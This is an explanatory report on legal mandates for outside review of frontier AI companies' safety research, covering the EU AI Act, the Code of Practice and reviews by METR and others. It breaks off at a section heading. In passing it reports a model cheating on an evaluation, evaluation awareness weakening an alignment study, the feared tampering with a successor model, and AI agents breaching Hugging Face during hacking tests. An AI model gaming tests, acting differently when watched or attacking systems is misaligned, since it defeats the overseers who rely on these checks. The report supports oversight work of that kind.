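# Legal mandates for third-party review of frontier AI developers' internal safety research

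## What would it mean to require outside review of a company's safety research?

Outside review of AI safety research means that people who do not work for an AI company examine its research into whether its models are dangerous. This report covers frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies do most of the safety research on their own models and rely largely on that research to decide whether to release or use them.

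Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. When developers let outsiders see confidential material, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A legal mandate would leave developers less discretion over this access, and how much less would depend on how the law defined "review".

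### What the research consists of

Internal safety research means a developer's own evaluations, alignment studies, safeguard tests and risk assessments, with the data and records behind them.

An evaluation tests what a model can do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model as a malicious user might. The aim was to test whether the model could then reach what OpenAI classes as "High" biological or cyber capability. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls this the core safety question of the launch.

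An alignment study examines whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic ran one on its model Claude Opus 4.6 as part of a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low. However, METR suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the study had missed.

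Safeguard tests measure whether protections work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, gives the example of a developer that trains a model to behave well and must then show that the training reduces harmful outputs to an acceptable level. A risk assessment combines such evidence to reach a conclusion. For instance, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued in one section that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development.

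Any of these can determine whether a model is released because of how developers make that decision. Most publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. In the usual procedure, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, staff first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold. Only models that cross it require safeguards and a judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If testers mistake a model's refusal to answer for inability, a dangerous model can therefore be released without either, and if the model is downloadable, the developer cannot undo the release. The same problem arises earlier when the company uses a model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model might tamper with its own successor long before anyone outside has access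 to it.

### Three things people call an audit

A model evaluation is a test of what a model can or tends to do. Both developers and outsiders can run these tests, and most outside work so far has been of this kind. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern the models internally. Results can also depend heavily on method. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of how long a task this OpenAI model could handle was 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. The higher estimate is beyond the range where METR trusts its test.

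A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a law or its own published framework says. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe how one might go: the auditor turns the framework into a list of controls, then looks through documents and interviews staff to see whether each control is in place. They keep this apart from the question of whether the framework is any good, which they call adequacy. (They also prefer "review" for voluntary checks and "audit" for checks against legal duties, a distinction that few others observe.)

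In a research review, the reviewer checks whether a study's data, method and reasoning support its conclusion. The reviewer may rerun the tests, examine whether they measure what the developer says they measure, or trace the argument from the results to the safety claim. For example, the reviewer might ask whether a hacking exercise tests real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving.

The gpt-oss launch included a review of this sort. OpenAI gave METR (2025) a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier model that had gone through the same hostile retraining. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. One of the urgent recommendations concerned a biology test called ProtocolQA. It was the only one of four tests on which an earlier OpenAI model had not beaten the expert baseline, so its result mattered a great deal. An early version of the test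 had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

The review was limited, though. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological and chemical capability, but it did not show them to METR. The reviewers could therefore check how OpenAI had measured the model, but they did not know what score would have counted as dangerous.

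Anthropic's section on automated research shows why the distinction matters. The company argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recounts that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, since the model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the company's automated tests. The key question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

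Five of the 16 participants at first gave some other answer. Anthropic followed up with them individually and then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the original report did not adequately support the claim, but agreed with the claim anyway, partly because its own tests of the model pointed the same way. So an outside evaluation of the model had given no cause for alarm. A compliance audit probably wouldn't have either, since Anthropic had written a risk assessment with a conclusion and reasons, though this is inference because nobody conducted one. Finding the fault required reading the survey itself. Anthropic's conclusion was probably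 right in this case, but the same survey could have produced the same reassurance about a more dangerous model.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes a series of such attacks on business and government websites during tests that year. California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Three outside researchers investigated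 the breach and were on site for six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Meanwhile, developers said that AI did part of their research, which raised the prospect of safety studies that no person had fully carried out or checked.

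### What a law can do about it

If the law requires outside review, a company that goes without it breaks the law. For example, Homewood and colleagues point out that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires certain online platforms and search engines to undergo independent compliance audits.

A rule that only permits outside review is much weaker than one that requires it. Under Anthropic's internal rules, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body, may request an external review of a risk report, but the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. A law can also reward review. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing rules, which would give developers that want public contracts a reason to hire an auditor but would require nothing of other developers. A duty to disclose whether any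 outside review took place is the weakest option, because a company can comply by truthfully reporting that there was none.

Reports of new "audit laws" often blur these differences. California's governor signed two laws on evaluators in 2026, one on standards for independent verification organizations (private assessors with a government credential) and one creating a registry. Jefferson Public Radio reports that he left it to a group of experts whether to require evaluators inside the companies.

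Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations facing a legal requirement tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, counters that companies may stage voluntary tests to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. O'Shaughnessy's objection seems most serious for compliance audits, where a company knows the minimum in advance. It is weaker when reviewers are free to choose which study to examine.

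The law can give outsiders access to the research in three ways. The first is to make the company hire a private reviewer. This brings in expertise that governments may lack, but it makes the reviewer dependent on the company. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Contracts can add to the dependence. OpenAI's published terms require assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and Anthropic held a general veto over METR's review of its risk report, though METR says Anthropic made no redactions. An open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings. A statute could impose such terms, which would otherwise be left to the contract.

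The second route is review by a public authority that can demand documents or inspect premises. Its powers come from statute, so the company neither picks the examiner nor approves the text of the review. Finding the staff is harder. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. Few regulators could hire on that scale. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments for technical skill and speed.

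The third is disclosure by an insider, an employee who knows that a study is flawed and tells a regulator, a reviewer or the public. The law's role is to protect that employee. Insiders already have the access that everyone else must negotiate for, but their disclosures can't be scheduled, because they depend on someone noticing the flaw and being willing to take the risk. The terms of a private review can also narrow this route. Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

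### Five questions to put to any law

Whichever route a law takes, five questions bring out how far it reaches:

1. Whom does it cover?
2. What must the reviewer examine: the model, the company's compliance, or the research?
3. What access does the reviewer get to data, systems and staff?
4. Who receives the result?
5. What follows if the company refuses?

In November 2026, OpenAI voluntarily signed agreements with four outside assessors, an example of third-party review without a mandate. The agreements cover only OpenAI, which linked them to its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. Their scope is broad and includes review of its research. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, will look for what is missing from OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, while Apollo Research will test claims about, for example, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers.

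The dispute is over access. OpenAI offers model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data and conversations with researchers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Chiodo would agree with Von Arx that assessors need to talk to employees, since he thinks an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask is no better off than one with nothing. He also worries that auditors given a desk and a badge will make friends and stop criticising, which is a reason to keep some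 distance even when access is good.

Apollo Research will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish anything based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A statute could go further and respond to a refusal with a fine, an order to produce the material, or a delay to the model's release.

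## Does the EU AI Act require an outside body to certify general-purpose models?

The EU AI Act does not require an outside body to certify general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) tests its own model, documents the results and answers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act does require an independent organisation to check some products before sale, all of them "high-risk AI systems".

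The difference arises partly because the Act treats AI systems, rather than models, as products. A system has a use, such as sorting job applications, for which lawmakers can write requirements. A model is a component that thousands of systems may share. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for models, and negotiators added them later in a separate chapter with its own method of supervision.

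### The procedure for high-risk systems

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. EU lawyers call this conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out different procedures for different kinds of system, so the provider must first work out which kind it has.

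Annex III lists sensitive uses. For most of them, including hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, the provider follows the internal control procedure (Annex VI), which involves nobody outside the company. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

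Biometric systems, such as those that identify faces at a distance or infer emotions, are the exception on this list. Their providers can use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise, including when no such standards or specifications exist, they must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state designates to certify products before sale. Providers that meet the standards may still choose this route.

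Under Annex VII, the notified body first assesses the quality management system and then the technical documentation. It gets access to the data that the provider used to train and test the system. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it runs its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can access the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means of checking have failed. The body then issues or refuses a certificate, and returns for periodic audits. Of the Act's procedures before sale, this comes closest to a research review, because the assessor can question how the provider tested the system as well as whether it did.

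A second group is AI systems used as safety components in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. These follow the procedure in the product law, with the AI requirements added, so whether a notified body takes part depends mostly on the product. If the product law lets manufacturers avoid outside assessment by applying standards, they can do so only if they also apply standards, or the Commission's specifications, that cover the AI requirements. Any high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned and documented the change at the first assessment.

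These requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the requirements because standards and national authorities were behind schedule. They did not change the date for general-purpose models, so those duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

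The Omnibus also brings notified bodies a little closer to frontier developers. The AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it must arrange the outside assessment if such a system needs one. It delegates the assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf at the provider's expense. The provision excludes AI in regulated products, so it will chiefly affect biometric systems. If OpenAI sold an emotion-recognition system built on one of its own models, a notified body might examine that system, but it would have no reason to check whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

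### What the Act asks of model providers

Articles 51 to 55 cover general-purpose models. Article 51 defines which of them have "systemic risk" and so carry extra duties. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

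Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it. The provider can argue that the model's particular characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk. The Commission keeps a public list of models classified as having systemic risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes. This official decision covers only how the Act classifies a model, not whether the model is safe enough to sell.

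The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires providers to keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and to give it to the AI Office on request. This duty does not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence with public parameters, unless they have systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires the evaluation criteria, metrics and methods. The required minimum does not include raw data, transcripts or internal disagreements about a result, so access to those depends on the Commission's separate powers to demand information.

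Providers outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative under Article 54, with the same exception for open-source models. The representative verifies that the documentation exists and that the provider has met its duties, and must resign and inform the AI Office if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. The representative is perhaps the only outsider that the Act's rules on models require a company to involve. But the company chooses the representative, and the Act does not require it to be independent or have any technical skill.

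The extra duties for models with systemic risk are in *Article 55*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Article 55(1) requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
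- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

All four duties fall on the provider. Article 55 mentions no assessor, certificate or pre-release approval.

Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice to show compliance, and the current code asks its signatories for some external evaluation. Once there is a standard, following it creates a presumption of conformity, so the authorities treat the provider as compliant as far as the standard covers the duty. A provider that uses neither must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. It could offer either an independent audit or its own work as evidence.

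A code carries less legal weight than a standard. The Omnibus states that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. It also removed the Commission's power to adopt a formal act giving a code general validity across the EU. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. So a company that signs the code has a recognised way to show that it complies, but the Commission can still find that it does not.

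### What happened to Parliament's independent experts

An earlier draft of the Act gave outsiders a more central role. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments that added Article 28b on "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. Before release, providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks by appropriate methods, "such as with the involvement of independent experts". The draft used similar wording for evaluations of a model's safety, predictability and cybersecurity.

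Parliament's text would have made outside experts a normal part of the work without quite requiring them. "Such as" introduces an example, so a provider could have argued that some other method was appropriate. The text also did not specify who counted as independent or what the experts could see, and it gave them no power to stop a release.

The reference to independent experts was dropped in negotiations with the EU's member states. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", so a company can do all the testing itself. A recital also can't create a duty of its own, although courts use recitals to interpret the articles. Annex XI likewise calls for a description of providers' internal or external adversarial testing "where applicable". Elsewhere, the Act lets the regulator appoint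 independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

A lawyer could still argue that Article 55 sometimes requires outside testing, because evaluations must reflect the state of the art. If serious developers all came to use external evaluators, a company that used none might fail to meet that standard. That argument would depend on expert practice at the time, and recital 114 counts against it because it refers to internal "or" external testing.

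### Research before release, and models that stay inside the company

Much safety research concerns models that no customer has used, and the Act covers such work only in part. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The word "solely" means that the exclusion would not apply to a commercial model that staff also use for research. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to a model that a company builds only to automate its own AI research, since it is debatable whether such commercial research is "scientific".

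Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Taken alone, this would exempt most of the studies behind a release decision, but once the model is released, the provider must document how the model was trained and tested. Article 55 also covers risks that stem from development, and under recital 114, providers should evaluate models, "in particular" before the first release. For released models, Article 2(8) therefore mainly delays when a company must account for its earlier research, though a company that never releases its model may never have to do so.

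Much therefore depends on when a model counts as placed on the market. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 cover ordinary cases, such as selling access through an API, as well as some internal use. Its *General FAQ* on the guidelines includes models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

Recital 97 exempts ordinary general-purpose models from the Act's obligations for models when they are used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into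 service, and it rules out the exemption for internal use if the model has systemic risk.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, reads the Act more narrowly. It says that the Act regulates only models on the EU market, and that both Article 2(8) and the definition of a general-purpose model exclude models still in research or development. Apollo Research argues that the Article 2(8) exclusion covers only the time before a model is first deployed, even internally, so it would end when the company's staff start using the model for real work. It accepts that this is less certain for general-purpose models, citing the wording of Article 2(1)(a).

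The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers that place *systems* on the market or put them into service, but for *models* it mentions only placing on the market. The Commission's broader reading uses Recital 97 to fill this gap, whereas the narrower reading has the advantage of relying on binding articles. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the systemic-risk rules better, because a dangerous model can do harm without having customers. Geography may matter more in practice, because "putting into service" means supply for first use *in the Union*. Even on the broader reading, a company that used an unreleased model only at its California offices could argue that the Act did not apply to it.

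Participants in the Omnibus consultations asked for guidance on how both research exclusions work in practice. Guidance would show how the Commission intends to act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation.

### Should notified bodies certify models?

The first argument for using notified bodies is independence. METR reviewed Anthropic's survey on automated research and found a missing answer that the company had counted as a no, but it could do the review only because Anthropic had agreed. Under a procedure like Annex VII, the company could not sell the model without an outside review. One objection is that the provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, so a body that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the companies they assess. The Omnibus also partly addresses the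 provider's choice of body, because for systems under the AI Office the Commission delegates the work and can withdraw the delegation, but the provider still pays.

Another argument for certification is that it would put the check before release. The model rules let a company release a model first and answer questions later, which works poorly for a downloadable model that nobody can recall. But a certificate would not address harm during development or internal use, and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Covering that harm would require making the certificate a condition of internal use as well as sale, which would go well beyond how EU product law normally works.

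Opponents can reply that hardly anyone is qualified to do the work, and the EU's difficulties with its existing procedure support this. The Omnibus lets notified bodies from other product sectors assess high-risk AI before they have a designation under the AI Act, and gives them until 28 January 2028 to apply for one. Notified bodies may seek designation for generative AI systems, but the Omnibus lists no category for a general-purpose model on its own. Supporters could answer that assessors will not train staff for work that no law requires. Article 43 also allows for changes in capacity, since the Commission may extend notified-body assessment to more Annex III systems after considering how well internal control works and whether enough bodies are available.

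The lack of settled standards is a harder problem. Certifying a model means confirming that it meets a requirement, and it isn't clear what requirement a frontier model would have to meet. Evaluation results can depend heavily on method, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, so a notified body would have to choose a method itself or certify only that the company had followed its own. Yet the Act requires providers of biometric systems to use a notified body when no standard exists. The comparison is limited, because biometric systems can be assessed against detailed legal requirements, while Article 55 refers mainly to the state of the art.

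Models also change quickly, and a certificate might describe a version that the company has already replaced. If every substantial modification required a new assessment, as it does for high-risk systems, developers might have to wait for approval even to release safety fixes. An outside body could instead certify the company's testing process and audit it regularly, as notified bodies already do with quality management systems. That would be faster, but the review would be more like a compliance audit, and a company with a sound process can still produce a bad study.

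The Commission could not introduce certification of general-purpose models on its own. The Act lets it change the computing threshold and update what providers must document, but its power to extend notified-body assessment covers only high-risk systems. Certification would need new legislation from Parliament and the member states.

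## What does the EU Code of Practice make developers show to outsiders?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to let independent evaluators test those models before and after release. It also asks them to send the AI Office a detailed report on their own safety work. But the Code gives outside evaluators no general right to check that work, and the AI Office receives most of it as descriptions and results rather than full data and records.

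The AI Act lets providers assess their own models, so outside evaluators enter the process through the Code. The Code's safety and security chapter is the only one that deals with systemic risk; the others cover transparency and copyright. Experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months drafting the safety and security chapter, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

### Who has signed, and what a signature does

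In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A further company, xAI, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list has shrunk a little, since Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 signatories at the start. Most of the listed companies will probably never need the safety chapter. Its chairs drafted it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

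Meta, the most prominent developer missing from the list of signatories, announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* briefing. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

Signing the Code creates no new legal duties, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. It gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its existing duties under the Act. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who led the drafting of the safety chapter, state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

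A signatory that skipped outside testing would therefore be breaking a promise, but not necessarily the law. It would still have to convince the AI Office that it had met Article 55 in some other way, as Meta must. UGGC Avocats notes that the Commission has announced stricter controls for companies that don't sign. The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, has some say in how signatories apply the Code.

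### Testing before release

The main duty to involve outsiders is in Appendix 3.5. Before a signatory places a model on the market, it must carry out a full assessment of the model's systemic risks. Four of these are compulsory for every model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

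Besides running its own evaluations, the company must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" run some. This duty applies "with regards to the systemic risk", so a company that hired only a biosecurity evaluator would arguably not have met it for loss of control.

The timing of external evaluation limits what it can achieve, because evaluators will often arrive when the model is nearly finished, and the company may have been using it internally for some time by then. During development, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computing power. These tests don't have to follow Appendix 3, so they need not involve outsiders.

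To qualify, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models, and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. "Independent external" means that the evaluator does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and that the company does not control its conclusions.

Under that definition, a small nonprofit that earns most of its income from one developer looks financially dependent on it, but the Code gives no figure for how much income counts as dependence. The AI Office has started to work on this. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop in July 2026 where the AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. Experts from 19 organisations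 attended and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence in particular. The AI Office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

### When a company can do without outside testers

A model needs no external evaluation for a given risk if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out.

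The company then compares the two. The new model must not score higher on up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, except for negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way the harm could happen, or know of any change in design or safeguards that could make the harm materially more likely or worse.

This exception makes sense for a cheaper version of a model that the company already sells, and it will rarely cover a new flagship. But if the reference model dates from before July 2025, it may never have had any outside testing. The Code is also unclear on whether a model released without external evaluation can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, a company could release a series of slightly stronger models, each similar enough to the last to qualify, without an outsider testing any of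 them. The AI Office would at least see this, because the company has to justify each use of the exception in its report.

A company may also go without external evaluators if it searches for them but fails to appoint any. It must start the search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

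There are few qualified evaluators, so a developer may search in good faith and find no one. But evaluators can also turn down work because the terms are bad. Suppose a developer offers four days of testing and insists on a veto over publication, and every evaluator refuses. The search has then failed mainly because of the developer's own choices. The AI Office could object that the Code requires adequate time, so a developer offering only four days did not genuinely search. It would have more trouble objecting to the veto, because Appendix 3.5 contains no rule on publication.

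### How much the evaluators get to see

Appendix 3.4 sets the access standard for internal and external evaluation teams alike. Besides the model itself, "adequate access" can include:

- the model's activations, which are the numbers inside it as it processes a request;
- its gradients, which show how changes to those numbers or to its parameters would alter its output;
- its logits, the raw scores from which it picks each word;
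- its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers;
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests.

The helpful-only version is important because testers can otherwise mistake a refusal for inability.

Evaluators should also get information "as appropriate", including relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results. They need enough computing power, and enough engineering help to fix software bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is. Under the Code, at least 20 business days to evaluate a model is appropriate for most risks and methods. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, which makes it harder to train a model to do well on the same tests.

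In practice, outside evaluators have often had much less than this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reviewed published evaluation reports and found that evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Many can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with the chain of thought, but can't examine its internal workings. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that the usual timetable was much shorter than the Code's drafters had in mind, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic departed from the Code, which gives 20 days as an example, not a minimum.

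Much depends on the word "appropriate". The Code defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through "best practices", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access to match each of the three:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
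| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read outputs | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as activations or word probabilities | Substantial | State of the art | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full internals, including the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | More innovative methods | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

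These levels are a proposal and do not bind the AI Office. If the Office adopted them, AL1 would probably be too low for most flagship models, because the Code's opening recitals state that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art. Best practice also has a weakness as a standard. The Code defines it as the methods that providers of these models accept as best, so developers content with black-box testing help to keep the standard low.

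The argument for deeper access is that evaluators find more problems. Evaluators with access to a model's activations can attack it more effectively than they could with questions alone, so they miss fewer dangerous abilities. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, argue that latent risks can go unnoticed unless evaluators examine a model's internals. More time and information also reduce false alarms, because evaluators can rerun tests and correct their mistakes. Evaluators who see the company's internal results and methods can find blind spots and badly chosen thresholds. METR could not check the thresholds in its gpt-oss review because OpenAI did not share them.

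Developers have some reason to hesitate before giving outsiders this access. Evaluators can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. A helpful-only model could assist a malicious evaluator with a cyberattack, and people who assess several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of every action and rooms where reviewers read documents on site, though they concede some technical solutions aren't ready at scale. Their view that the risks are manageable seems right for documents, since auditors have long worked under such controls, but less certain for access to the internals of a large model.

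The Code has also been used to assess companies that never signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared eight companies' testing of one model each against Appendices 3.4 and 3.5. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI appear on the Commission's list of signatories to the safety chapter, so the comparison measures Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba against a standard they never accepted.

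### Access after release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a released model. The evaluators get the model's most capable version on the market, any chain of thought it has, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are also exempt from this requirement. The company chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria, which can be stricter for access to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may provide access online, on its premises or on its own hardware, or publish the model's parameters for anyone to download.

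Unlike Appendix 3.5, the measure bars a company from retaliating against evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the findings. So the company can't sue evaluators or cut off their accounts because of an embarrassing result. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety, use their findings as a threat or ignore the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

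Under that procedure, the company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. This gives the company about six weeks, which is enough time to fix many flaws but not to suppress a result. OpenAI has a rule that assessors need written approval to publish. If it applied that rule to evaluators under Measure 3.5 and withheld approval indefinitely, it would depart from the Code.

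Oddly, the better protection comes after release. Evaluators who test a model before release could still affect the decision to release it, but the Code does not limit how long a company may withhold their findings. They must be free of the company's control "in reaching conclusions", which doesn't obviously include freedom to publish them.

The AI Office has begun to explain what it expects from monitoring after release. At a Signatory Taskforce meeting in July 2026, it said that data on how people use a model can inform the company's risk assessment, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Companies hold that data, and Measure 3.5 does not require them to share it with outside evaluators.

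### Outside checks on security and management

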